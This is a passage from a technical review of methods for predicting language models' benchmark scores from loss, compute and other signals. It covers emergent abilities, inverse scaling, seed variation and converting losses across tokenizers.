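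Which loss predicted better depended on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, using the loss on ordinary web text rather than the loss on correct answers reduced the relative error for the 7-billion-parameter model from 16.9% to 1.4%. On MMLU, the loss on correct answers did better. Bhagia and colleagues recommend it for general use, since a new task may have little in common with web text.

They also looked for a way developers could tell in advance which predictions would be unreliable. On ten tasks, they measured how much the answer loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model, and compared this with the error of the second step. The correlation was 0.82, but most of it comes from WinoGrande, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Among the other nine tasks, the correlation is only about 0.33. Noisy tasks may well be harder to predict,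 but ten tasks are too few to estimate how much harder.

### How errors pass from one step to the next

On a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 1 with steepness k, a small error ΔL in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy Q by about

ΔQ ≈ k · Q(1 − Q) · ΔL

At the midpoint Q is 0.5, so Q(1 − Q) is 0.25. With a steepness of 5 per nat, a loss error of 0.05 shifts the forecast score by 5 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0625, or about 6 percentage points. An error of 0.05 in a loss of 2 is only 2.5%, which most researchers would call a good fit. Half a nat beyond the midpoint, where the curve reaches 92%, the same loss error shifts the forecast by less than 2 points. Forecasts are therefore most sensitive to loss error on the tasks where a developer expects the most progress. On a four-option test the curve runs only from 25% to 100%, so these errors shrink by a quarter.

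The second curve has errors of its own. If the estimated midpoint is off by 0.05 nats, the effect is the same as that of an equal error in the loss. The two errors can add up or cancel. Bhagia and colleagues measured each step separately for the 7-billion model, by giving the second step the model's true loss:

| Task | Error in predicted loss | Error in accuracy from the true loss | Error in accuracy from the predicted loss |
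|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| WinoGrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |

The errors from the two curves added up on ARC-Challenge but partly cancelled on BoolQ and WinoGrande, where the full forecast was more accurate than the one made from the true loss. An accurate full forecast is therefore weak evidence that either curve is right.

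### Forecasting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple argue that predicting loss first makes forecasts of benchmark scores less accurate, and that developers can skip this step. They did 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and tested the models on 12 benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, factual knowledge, math and programming. Three quarters of the training text came from the web, 15% was code and 10% was math.

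After correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing, they fit

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the corrected accuracy and A and α are positive constants for each benchmark. Taking logarithms again gives log(−log Q) = log A − α log C, so the points should lie on a straight line. Suppose that α is 0.3 and a model trained with 10^20 operations has a corrected accuracy of 0.20. Then −log Q is 1.61, and every tenfold increase in compute cuts it in half:

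| Compute | −log Q | Q | Accuracy on a four-option test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.21 | 0.04 | 28% |
| 10^20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 10^21 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 58% |
| 10^22 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 75% |
| 10^23 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 86% |

The curve this law predicts climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The measured curves for ARC-Easy and HellaSwag also bend upward at low compute and level off later, which a plain power law for accuracy cannot reproduce. The law has only two constants and no term for irreducible error, on the assumption that unlimited compute would bring a perfect score. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain mislabelled questions.

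They tested the law by fitting it to runs with at most 6 × 10^21 operations and 20 tokens per parameter, then predicting the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average relative error over the 12 benchmarks was 4.7%, which corresponds to 2.0 percentage points. The relative error ranged from 0.6% on the science questions of SciQ to 13.4% on the programming benchmark LBPP. The largest error in percentage points was 5.6, on the math problems of GSM8K. A more flexible formula with six constants, which lets the curve change direction once, did about as well, with an average relative error of 5.0%.

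They also built two-stage forecasts from the same runs, using the loss on correct answers. On the held-out larger models, the direct law had a mean relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.7% for the two-stage forecast that used a straight line in the second step and 6.4% for the one that used a logistic curve. These averages appear to cover only five multiple-choice benchmarks and no math or programming, since the direct law's errors on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag average 1.96%.

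A developer could not have seen the problem in the data used for fitting, where the two-stage fits explained 94% and 97% of the variation in scores, against 99% for the direct law. On ARC-Challenge, the two-stage logistic fit matched the small models better than the six-constant formula did but predicted the large models worse. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the problem to compounding errors. They tried several intermediate measures, including the Brier score, and all tracked accuracy closely, so a poor choice of measure is unlikely to be the cause.

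Two extensions cover cases that compute alone cannot describe. The first, −log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, covers models with different numbers of tokens per parameter. Its relative error on held-out runs was 6.4%. The second, for programming, adds the number of sampled answers, k. The negative logarithm of pass@k falls as a power of k, and falls faster for models trained with more compute, so extra attempts help those models more. The error of this formula on held-out data was 7.9%.

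### Why earlier direct forecasts did worse

Earlier work reached the opposite conclusion. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy from model size and data in a single step, their predictions were off by more than 30 points on average. Chen and colleagues also found that direct forecasts were less accurate than FLP.

| Forecast | Predictor | Target's compute relative to the largest fitted model | Error |
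|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Loss on web text | About 24 times | 0.05% to 2.9% of the average error rate |
| Chen and colleagues | Loss on mixed text | 5 and 10 times | At most 5% and 10% of the score |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Loss on correct answers | 3,800 times | Slight underestimate |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Loss on correct answers | About 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |
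| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average |

The choice of formula explains part of the conflict. Chen and colleagues tested a direct method that fits a plain power law to the raw score, which Krajewski and colleagues reject because it cannot produce an S-shaped curve. Extrapolation distance may also matter, since the ladder forecasts reached much further than the Apple ones. But when Krajewski and colleagues restricted the fits to smaller runs, the direct law stayed fairly stable and the two-stage fits often got worse.

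The amount of data probably matters too. A direct fit needs many finished runs that score above chance, and the Apple team had trained models at 48 compute budgets. On most of their benchmarks, Chen and colleagues had only three small models that scored above chance. A two-stage forecast can also use the intermediate checkpoints from each run, which makes it attractive to a developer who can do only a few training runs.

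The direct law also holds only for a given mixture of training data. Krajewski and colleagues trained another set of models on C4, a filtered collection of English web pages, at 44 compute budgets. The law fitted these models well on eight tasks, but the models stayed at chance on code and math at every budget. Similarly, Gadre and colleagues had found that their laws often failed to predict the loss on code of models trained on C4.

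Krajewski and colleagues list other limits. Their fits are unreliable below some amount of compute, which differs between tasks. They tested neither mixture-of-experts models nor post-trained ones, and they give no uncertainty intervals for their forecasts. They also have no explanation for why accuracy should follow this formula. A benchmark score combines results on easy and hard questions, and a different mix of questions could produce a different curve, even one with steps.

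### Predictors that use more than the average loss

A single average discards most of what a developer can measure about a model. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) use more of this information and train a neural network, NeuNeu, to predict accuracy without choosing a formula in advance. NeuNeu takes the accuracies from the first part of a training run and the probabilities that the model currently assigns to 256,000 tokens of validation text, and outputs a range of likely accuracies at a later point in the run. They trained it on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks.

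NeuNeu predicted the remaining benchmark scores of new runs from the first 20% of each run. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves fitted to each task. It also picked which of two runs would finish with the better score 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the logistic curves. Its 80% prediction intervals contained 78% of the results. It worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on tasks it had not seen in training.

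Each method had an advantage in this comparison. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves the true future loss, which no forecaster would have, but they gave only NeuNeu the early accuracies of the run it was predicting. A version of NeuNeu without any loss information achieved about 90% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from the flexible predictor and the early accuracies. The token probabilities accounted for the rest. Adding only their average brought no benefit over past accuracies alone, which supports the idea that averaging hides useful information. Because NeuNeu needs data from the start of a run, it can help a developer decide whether to continue one, but it can't forecast a model whose training hasn't begun. All 66 tasks have fixed answer options, so how well it forecasts tasks with written answers is unknown.

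Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look at a model's predictions on worked solutions instead of general text. They feed the model a solution written by an expert or a strong model and record its predictions at every token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right next step when given the previous ones. A benchmark score doesn't measure this partial ability because it only reflects whether the final answer was correct.

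At each token they compute ten measures, such as the loss, the rank of the expert's token among the model's guesses, and whether that token was in the top five. They average each measure in eight ways, for instance by giving rare tokens more weight, which makes 80 proxy metrics. One pass over the solutions is enough to compute all 80, without the model generating an answer.

To test the metrics, they used them to rank 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks in competition math, programming, graduate-level science and professional knowledge. They used the models' scores on four of the benchmarks to learn how to combine the metrics, then predicted the models' ranking on the other two, and repeated this for every possible choice of two. The mean rank correlation between the predicted and true order was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric chosen in the same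 way and 0.36 for the cross-entropy loss on web pages.

The low figure for loss shows that loss on web text is a poor guide for choosing between finished models from different developers. This is consistent with the findings on models with shared training data, because these 18 models differ in training data, tokenizer and post-training. The proxy metrics require known scores on related benchmarks, so they may succeed partly because models that do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others. Forecasts from benchmark scores alone also rely on this tendency.

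Patel and colleagues used tiny models to rank 25 collections of training text by how well a model with 1 billion parameters would perform after training on each. One proxy metric ordered more than 85% of the pairs of collections correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Ranking the collections equally well by small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times more compute.

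In the other experiment, they followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through pretraining. They fitted accuracy over the first 80,000 steps and used the fit to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points with the proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute, but the proxy metrics gave the best prediction on only five of the ten. On ARC-Easy, the prediction from loss was off by 0.1 points and the one from the proxy metrics by 4.9. The best metric also varies by task, and the developer has to choose it from early checkpoints.

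### When small runs are informative

Most of these methods start from small models, and many researchers have found that scaling laws fitted to models with fewer than 100 million parameters are unreliable. Lourie and colleagues trace much of this to poor tuning of the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters under many combinations of settings and fitted the loss law to the best run at each scale. They found no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations per scale, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256.

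Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few settings at each size will therefore tend to underestimate the small models, which bends the fitted curve. Shrinking the learning rate toward the end of training reduced the squared error of the extrapolation by 98%, while the method of counting parameters made little difference.

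This many runs are feasible because compute grows with the square of model size when the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size. One run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or about 65,000 with 4 million.

Tuning does not make long extrapolations reliable. Lourie and colleagues estimated the same law several times from separate samples, each with 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. The irreducible loss is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are far above it.

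In a comparison of two transformer designs, the one with normalization before each block had the lower loss at every size tested. When each design was fitted with its own irreducible loss, the curves crossed at larger sizes, so the other design was predicted to do better there. When both were assumed to have the same irreducible loss, the first design was predicted to stay ahead. The predicted winner at large scale therefore depended on an assumption that could not be checked with the small runs.

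## Which abilities do not improve smoothly as loss falls?

A forecast from small models works only if scores follow a regular curve, because the developer has to extend the curve that the small models trace. Researchers who report accurate forecasts often choose their tasks with this in mind. Gadre and colleagues, for example, averaged scores on only 17 of their 46 tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) used the same data to examine how accuracy changed with validation loss on all 46.

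Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved predictably. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five types.

| Type | What accuracy does as loss falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises with little scatter | HellaSwag |
| Inverse | Falls | Arithmetic with a redefined symbol |
| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling | CommonsenseQA |
| Noisy | Rises with wide scatter | WinoGrande |
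| Trendless | Stays flat, or scatters too much to show a trend | BoolQ |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | Three-digit addition |

The examples come from several experiments, and a task can change type from one experiment to another. Lourie and colleagues classified the plots by eye so that the result would not depend on one formula, and another researcher might classify some of them differently.

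### How the setup changes the trend

Ten of the tasks also appear in DataDecide, a separate collection of small open models. Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on C4, the collection of English web pages, to compare the two sets of models directly. The checkpoints came from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters.

Three of the ten tasks showed clearly different trends in the older data and in DataDecide. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose and fell in the older data but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. The two projects used different architectures and prompts, and the older version of the test had fewer answer options. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the DataDecide models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was easier to see in the older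 models, whose losses covered a wider range. On MMLU, accuracy rose in both sets, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter differed greatly.

An odd curve can also come from a mistake in the test. One version of the software that Gadre and colleagues used listed wrong answers as correct for Social IQa, so a better model could have received a worse score. Lourie and colleagues left that task out of their analysis.

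Which models look better at a given loss also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, a broader collection. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models did better than the C4 models at equal loss on C4, but worse at equal loss on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two groups performed the same at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models did much better at equal loss on code. The likely reason is that C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it has to be quite strong overall to match a RedPajama model's loss on code, and will tend to be better at English.

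### How much the 39% figure proves

All the data came from two projects, which may share biases that Lourie and colleagues did not notice. Most of the models were also small. A task that needs a large model looks flat when only small ones are tested, so the 39% figure applies only to these models and tasks. Lourie and colleagues call the forecasts unreliable under current practice but think better methods may help.

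The BoolQ results show that a wider range of losses can reveal a trend. The direct law of Krajewski and colleagues likewise requires models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and a developer who has only smaller models may not know what that amount is.

Averaging over tasks also gives smoother curves. But if 18 of 46 tasks improve by 20 points and the rest move up and down at random, the average rises by about 8 points without showing which tasks improved. Researchers propose better metrics as a third remedy. Lourie and colleagues conclude in their 2026 work on small-scale experiments that choosing metrics carefully reduces the irregularity but doesn't remove it.

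Recent experiments still include tasks that small models cannot do. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares standard transformers with models that reuse their layers or gain new ones during training. Five of its 22 tasks gave too little signal at the sizes tested. Across the whole suite, much of the new designs' improvement was associated with their lower pretraining loss. On some tasks, the new designs also predicted correct answers better than their loss would suggest, notably on several reading tests and one on closing brackets in the right order. The size of these extra gains is uncertain because the comparison assumes a straight-line relation between loss and task performance, and partly extends that line beyond the losses of the standard models.

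### Scores that fall as models improve

In 2022, the organizers of a contest called the *Inverse Scaling Prize* asked for important tasks on which larger language models do worse. They received more than 80 entries and gave prizes to 11. One winning task redefines a mathematical symbol. For example, the model is told that π now means 462 and is asked for π's first digit. The right answer is 4, but larger models are more likely to answer 3 because they have learned the usual value of π more firmly, which lowers their loss on ordinary text.

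Some of these declines reverse in larger models. In another winning task, the model reads about a bet with poor odds that happened to pay off and must judge whether the person was right to take it. Very small models guess. Somewhat larger ones answer yes because the bet paid off. Still larger ones take the odds into account and answer no, so accuracy falls and then rises, which researchers call U-shaped scaling. Google tested PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As the PaLM models grew, accuracy followed a U-shaped curve on 6 tasks, rose throughout on 1, and fell on the other 4. Extending the falling part of the six U-shaped curves would have predicted further decline where accuracy rose.

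Both patterns show that a lower loss does not always mean a better score. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that models with the same loss perform alike, since two such models may be equally bad at a task.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

The most disputed cases are tasks on which models stay at chance level until some scale and then improve quickly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they had 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

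Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability appears at a fixed scale. Google's LaMDA models, for instance, learned the arithmetic task only at 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 training operations. Better training data could make an ability appear in a smaller model.

The Word in Context test, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows why such cases are hard to predict. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was to blame. PaLM, which had a similar design, then scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 training operations, so more scale was enough. The next smaller PaLM model used about an eighth of that compute, and no model in between was tested, so the ability could have appeared abruptly or grown gradually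 between those two scales.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring method. Even if the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly as a model grows, a grader may accept an answer only when all of its L tokens are right. As in the simple case behind Gadre and colleagues' error law, the accuracy is then about

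accuracy = p^L

The table shows this for an answer of ten tokens.

| Probability of getting each token right | Answers that are fully right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, the probability rises by 0.15 and the number of wrong tokens falls by 1.5, but accuracy barely changes at first and then jumps by 49 points. The formula is only approximate because it assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true.

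"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. The share of fully correct answers jumped for longer answers as the models got larger. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer.

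A larger test also removed part of the jump. A model that answers 0.1% of problems correctly has a 90% chance of getting none right on a test of 100 problems, so it appears to have no ability. With 10,000 problems, it would get about ten right. After Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the sudden abilities that earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench. More than 92% of them appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, both of which count an answer as either right or wrong. This would be stronger evidence that the metrics produce the jumps if we knew how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, because the most common metrics will account for the most results of any kind. In a more direct test, they took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped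 and rescored them with the Brier score, which uses the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in image networks that had shown none. In one set of networks trained to compress and reconstruct pictures, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct pictures seemed to appear suddenly.

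If this is the whole explanation, a developer can still forecast the jump. In the table, someone who had measured 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 could predict 0.95 for the next model and calculate that it would answer 60% of the questions correctly. But Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported jumps are artifacts, and they don't rule out that language models can gain abilities suddenly.

### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

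Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden jumps, the loss on correct answers improved while the scores were still at chance. They judged the explanation incomplete because the improving loss did not show at what scale the scores would start to rise, and because the explanation did not account for why partial steps toward an answer should suddenly become better than chance.

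Later researchers found that some jumps persisted when they changed the metric. Du and colleagues found that even the probability of the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval began to improve only once loss fell below about 2.2. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that the jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA also remained with a continuous measure based on probabilities. Du and colleagues also warn that a Brier score can improve even when a model knows nothing about the questions, which makes the LaMDA result less decisive.

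Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability that jumps under one metric but improves gradually under another should still count as emergent. The answer depends on what one wants to know. An answer with one wrong digit is of little use to someone who needs a correct sum, so the jump in accuracy is real for that person. Snell and colleagues point out that many decisions, including policy decisions, depend on such all-or-nothing outcomes. A developer who wants a forecast can use any measure that improves early, if there is a reliable way to convert it into the outcome that matters.

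### Why the wrong options matter

For multiple-choice tests, this conversion is the difficult part. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed it one step at a time. A tester starts with the log-probability of the correct option and turns it into a probability p. The next step divides p by the total probability of all the available options:

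p(correct among the options) = p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(wrong options)]

The model's choice is the option with the highest probability, so the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which the loss on the correct answer does not measure.

Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong options 0.01, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 0.10 and the wrong ones 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02. Its loss on the correct answer is much lower, at 2.3 nats instead of 3.9, but it picks a wrong option.

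Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the rank correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer, but for only about 40% when it was that answer's share of the total probability of the options. Converting the shares to Brier scores made little further difference, while converting them to accuracy weakened the correlations again. The metrics ranked in the same order for most of the other benchmarks and model families.

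The Brier score therefore can't solve the forecasting problem, even where it makes a jump look smoother. It is calculated from each answer option's share of the probability, and those shares are already less closely linked to compute because they depend on the wrong options as well as the correct one.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain why these fluctuations need not cancel out over many questions. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only when one of the two has enough probability to compete with the correct answer. An average over all wrong options hides this. They suggest predicting the probability of every option on every question separately. This might work, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several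 orders of magnitude, and nobody had shown that such forecasts would work.

Mixing easy and hard questions in one test can also make the score stay flat and then jump. Wu and Lo (2024) grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, accuracy on hard questions fell and then rose, while accuracy on easy questions rose, fell, and then improved steadily. The overall score hardly moved at first because the changes in the two groups offset each other, and it began to climb when accuracy on the easy questions turned upward again. Krajewski and colleagues similarly suggest sorting a benchmark's questions by difficulty to find out when its score should be predictable.

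### Random variation between training runs

Most scaling plots show one training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that this can make a gradual change look sudden. Two runs of the same recipe differ in their random seed, a number that sets the initial parameters and the order of the training text. If a model learns an ability with some seeds but not others, a curve with one run per size can jump from one size to the next because the seed changed.

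Suppose the chance that a model learns an ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five model sizes, and a model scores 90% if it learns the ability and 0% if it doesn't. The average score over many runs rises steadily, from 9% to 81%. A developer who trains one model per size might see scores of 0%, 0%, 90%, 90% and 90%, which looks like a threshold at the third size. Another might see 0%, 90%, 0%, 90% and 90%.

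Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers that learned addition. They trained 200 models at each size on numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs and their average score grew gradually with size, but the most common score, which a single run is likely to get, jumped at certain sizes.

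There was also a real threshold, at a smaller model size. No single-layer model could add the longer numbers, and highly successful runs appeared quite abruptly at three layers. Most runs did not succeed until the models were larger, so someone with one run per size would have overestimated the size needed.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. So all-or-nothing scoring had not created the groups.

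Training many large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the smaller models split into a group with nearly 0% accuracy, which had failed to learn the answer format, and a group at or above the chance level of 25%. The larger models all scored around chance or better. With more than 20% MMLU questions, all the smaller models did too.

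This result also bears on whether loss determines ability. Across the 80 runs, training loss formed a single smooth cluster, but loss on MMLU answers formed separate clusters. Models with the same size, data and settings, and nearly equal average loss, could therefore differ a great deal on the test. But much of the difference was in whether they could answer in the right format, and a model with partly reset layers differs from one trained from scratch. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary pretraining runs of large models would split this way.

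Average scores can fall as models grow because fewer training runs succeed. Zhao and colleagues found this on a counting task over some ranges of model size, even though the successful models kept improving. Some U-shaped curves may therefore reflect a changing chance of success, and a developer would need several runs per size to find out.

### Forecasting a threshold from models below it

If every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no upward trend to extrapolate. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto still predicted performance on some BIG-Bench tasks by fitting smooth S-shaped curves to capabilities inferred from other benchmarks. Snell and colleagues instead fine-tuned weak models on the task, and found that the ability then appeared at a higher loss than it did without fine-tuning.

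They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and four tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. For each task, they described performance with a flat line that turns upward at a threshold:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss at which improvement starts, A is the slope after that point, and B is the score before it. Models of different sizes followed the same curve of score against loss, both with a few solved examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the threshold E, and more fine-tuning examples raised it further.

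They modeled this shift as

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C come from fitting. To predict what an ordinary model will do without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the handful of examples in a prompt.

For instance, let α be 1, k be 0.08 and C be 1.90, with natural logarithms. The threshold is then a loss of 2.56 with 4,000 fine-tuning examples and 2.34 with 250. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.2 can observe both thresholds. With five examples in the prompt, the formula gives a threshold of 2.03, so the developer would expect the ability to appear only in a better model.

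On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. In some cases, Snell and colleagues could predict the threshold from models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. But 0.1 nats is not a small error, because by the loss formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, lowering the loss from 2.3 to 2.2 takes nearly four times as much compute if parameters and data grow together. The method predicts only the loss at which improvement starts, not how high the score will go.

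Snell and colleagues hope developers could use such forecasts to prepare for dangerous abilities, such as writing malicious software, before any model has them. Developers would need suitable training examples and a test that measures the ability, and they would have to deliberately train models to do the dangerous task. In the four main tests, the researchers could check their predictions immediately because larger models had already passed the thresholds.

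## Can losses be compared across training data and tokenizers?

Snell and colleagues could state their thresholds as losses because all their models came from one family, with one tokenizer. Losses for models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek don't share a common scale. Converting them to one unit takes only arithmetic, but choosing which text to measure them on is harder, because models trained on different text are good at different things.

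### Bits per byte

Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text. The first model's tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens, and the model's loss is 2.0 nats per token. The second model's tokenizer cuts it into 200 longer tokens, and the model's loss is 2.4 nats per token. The second model has a higher loss per token, but its total loss is 200 × 2.4 = 480 nats, compared with 250 × 2.0 = 500 for the first, so it gave the text as a whole a higher probability.

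Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, write the conversion as

bits per byte = (T · ℓ)/(B · ln 2)

where T is the number of tokens, ℓ is the loss per token in nats and B is the length of the text in bytes. Dividing by ln 2, or about 0.693, turns nats into bits. The first model has 0.72 bits per byte and the second has 0.69, so the model with the higher loss per token is the better predictor.

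Some researchers use bits per character instead of bits per byte. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) splits bits per character into two factors, the loss per token and the number of tokens per character. Models in one family have the same number of tokens per character, so the loss per token is enough to rank them. Bits per character and bits per byte are equal on most English text, where a letter takes one byte. A Chinese character takes three bytes in the usual encoding, so 3 bits per character on Chinese text is 1 bit per byte.

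Both units also measure compression. A method called arithmetic coding can store a text exactly by using a model's predictions to give likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones. The length of the resulting code is almost exactly the model's total loss on the text in bits. At 0.69 bits per byte, a text would shrink to about 9% of its original size. Recovering the text also requires the model, which itself takes up a lot of space. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the model's size because it becomes negligible when one model compresses enough text.

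Measuring losses in a common unit does not remove every effect of the tokenizer. Many tokenizers add special tokens to mark the start or end of a document. These tokens don't correspond to any bytes in the text, so the tester has to decide whether to count the loss on them. A model that always saw a start marker in training may also predict the first words of a document badly without one.

Tokenizers also split numbers differently. One may turn 4096 into a single token and another into four digits. Bits per byte puts the two models' losses in the same unit, but the models still learned arithmetic from differently split numbers, and one may be better at arithmetic than its loss on ordinary text suggests.

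Loss also depends on the amount of preceding text, since more context makes the next token easier to predict. Huang and colleagues gave every model a window of 1,900 tokens and moved it forward 512 tokens at a time, so that most tokens had plenty of text before them. But 1,900 tokens cover 7,600 bytes if the average token has 4 bytes, and 9,500 if it has 5, so models with longer tokens still have a small advantage.

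### Loss-to-loss scaling laws

A model has a different loss on every kind of text. A loss-to-loss scaling law is a fitted curve that relates its loss on one dataset to its loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, proposed the form

L_y = K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on datasets x and y. E_x is the irreducible loss on x, so L_x − E_x is the part that more parameters and data could still remove. E_y is the loss on y when L_x equals E_x. K sets how much L_y changes for a given change in L_x, and κ sets how the curve bends. The relation is called a shifted power law because it becomes an ordinary power law when E_x and E_y are subtracted from the losses.

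If κ is 1, the relation is a straight line. Suppose K is 1 and L_x falls from 0.4 nats above its floor to 0.2 and then to 0. If κ is 2, L_y falls from 0.16 nats above its floor to 0.04 and then to 0, so the first step lowers L_y three times as much as the second. If κ is 0.5, L_y falls from 0.63 nats above its floor to 0.45 and then to 0, so most of the drop comes in the second step.

The floor E_y depends on the training data. A model with unlimited parameters, trained on unlimited English web pages, would still predict computer code worse than a model trained on code. Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated these floors and found that they were often well above the loss achievable by training on the target text, even when the training and target texts were fairly similar mixtures of web text.

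They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six collections of text. One collection was entirely code, another was mathematical, and the rest were mostly web text or mixtures of sources. They then trained one 3.3-billion-parameter model on each collection, with 20 times the compute of the largest model used to fit the curves. The curves mostly predicted these larger models well, though results on some tasks were noisy.

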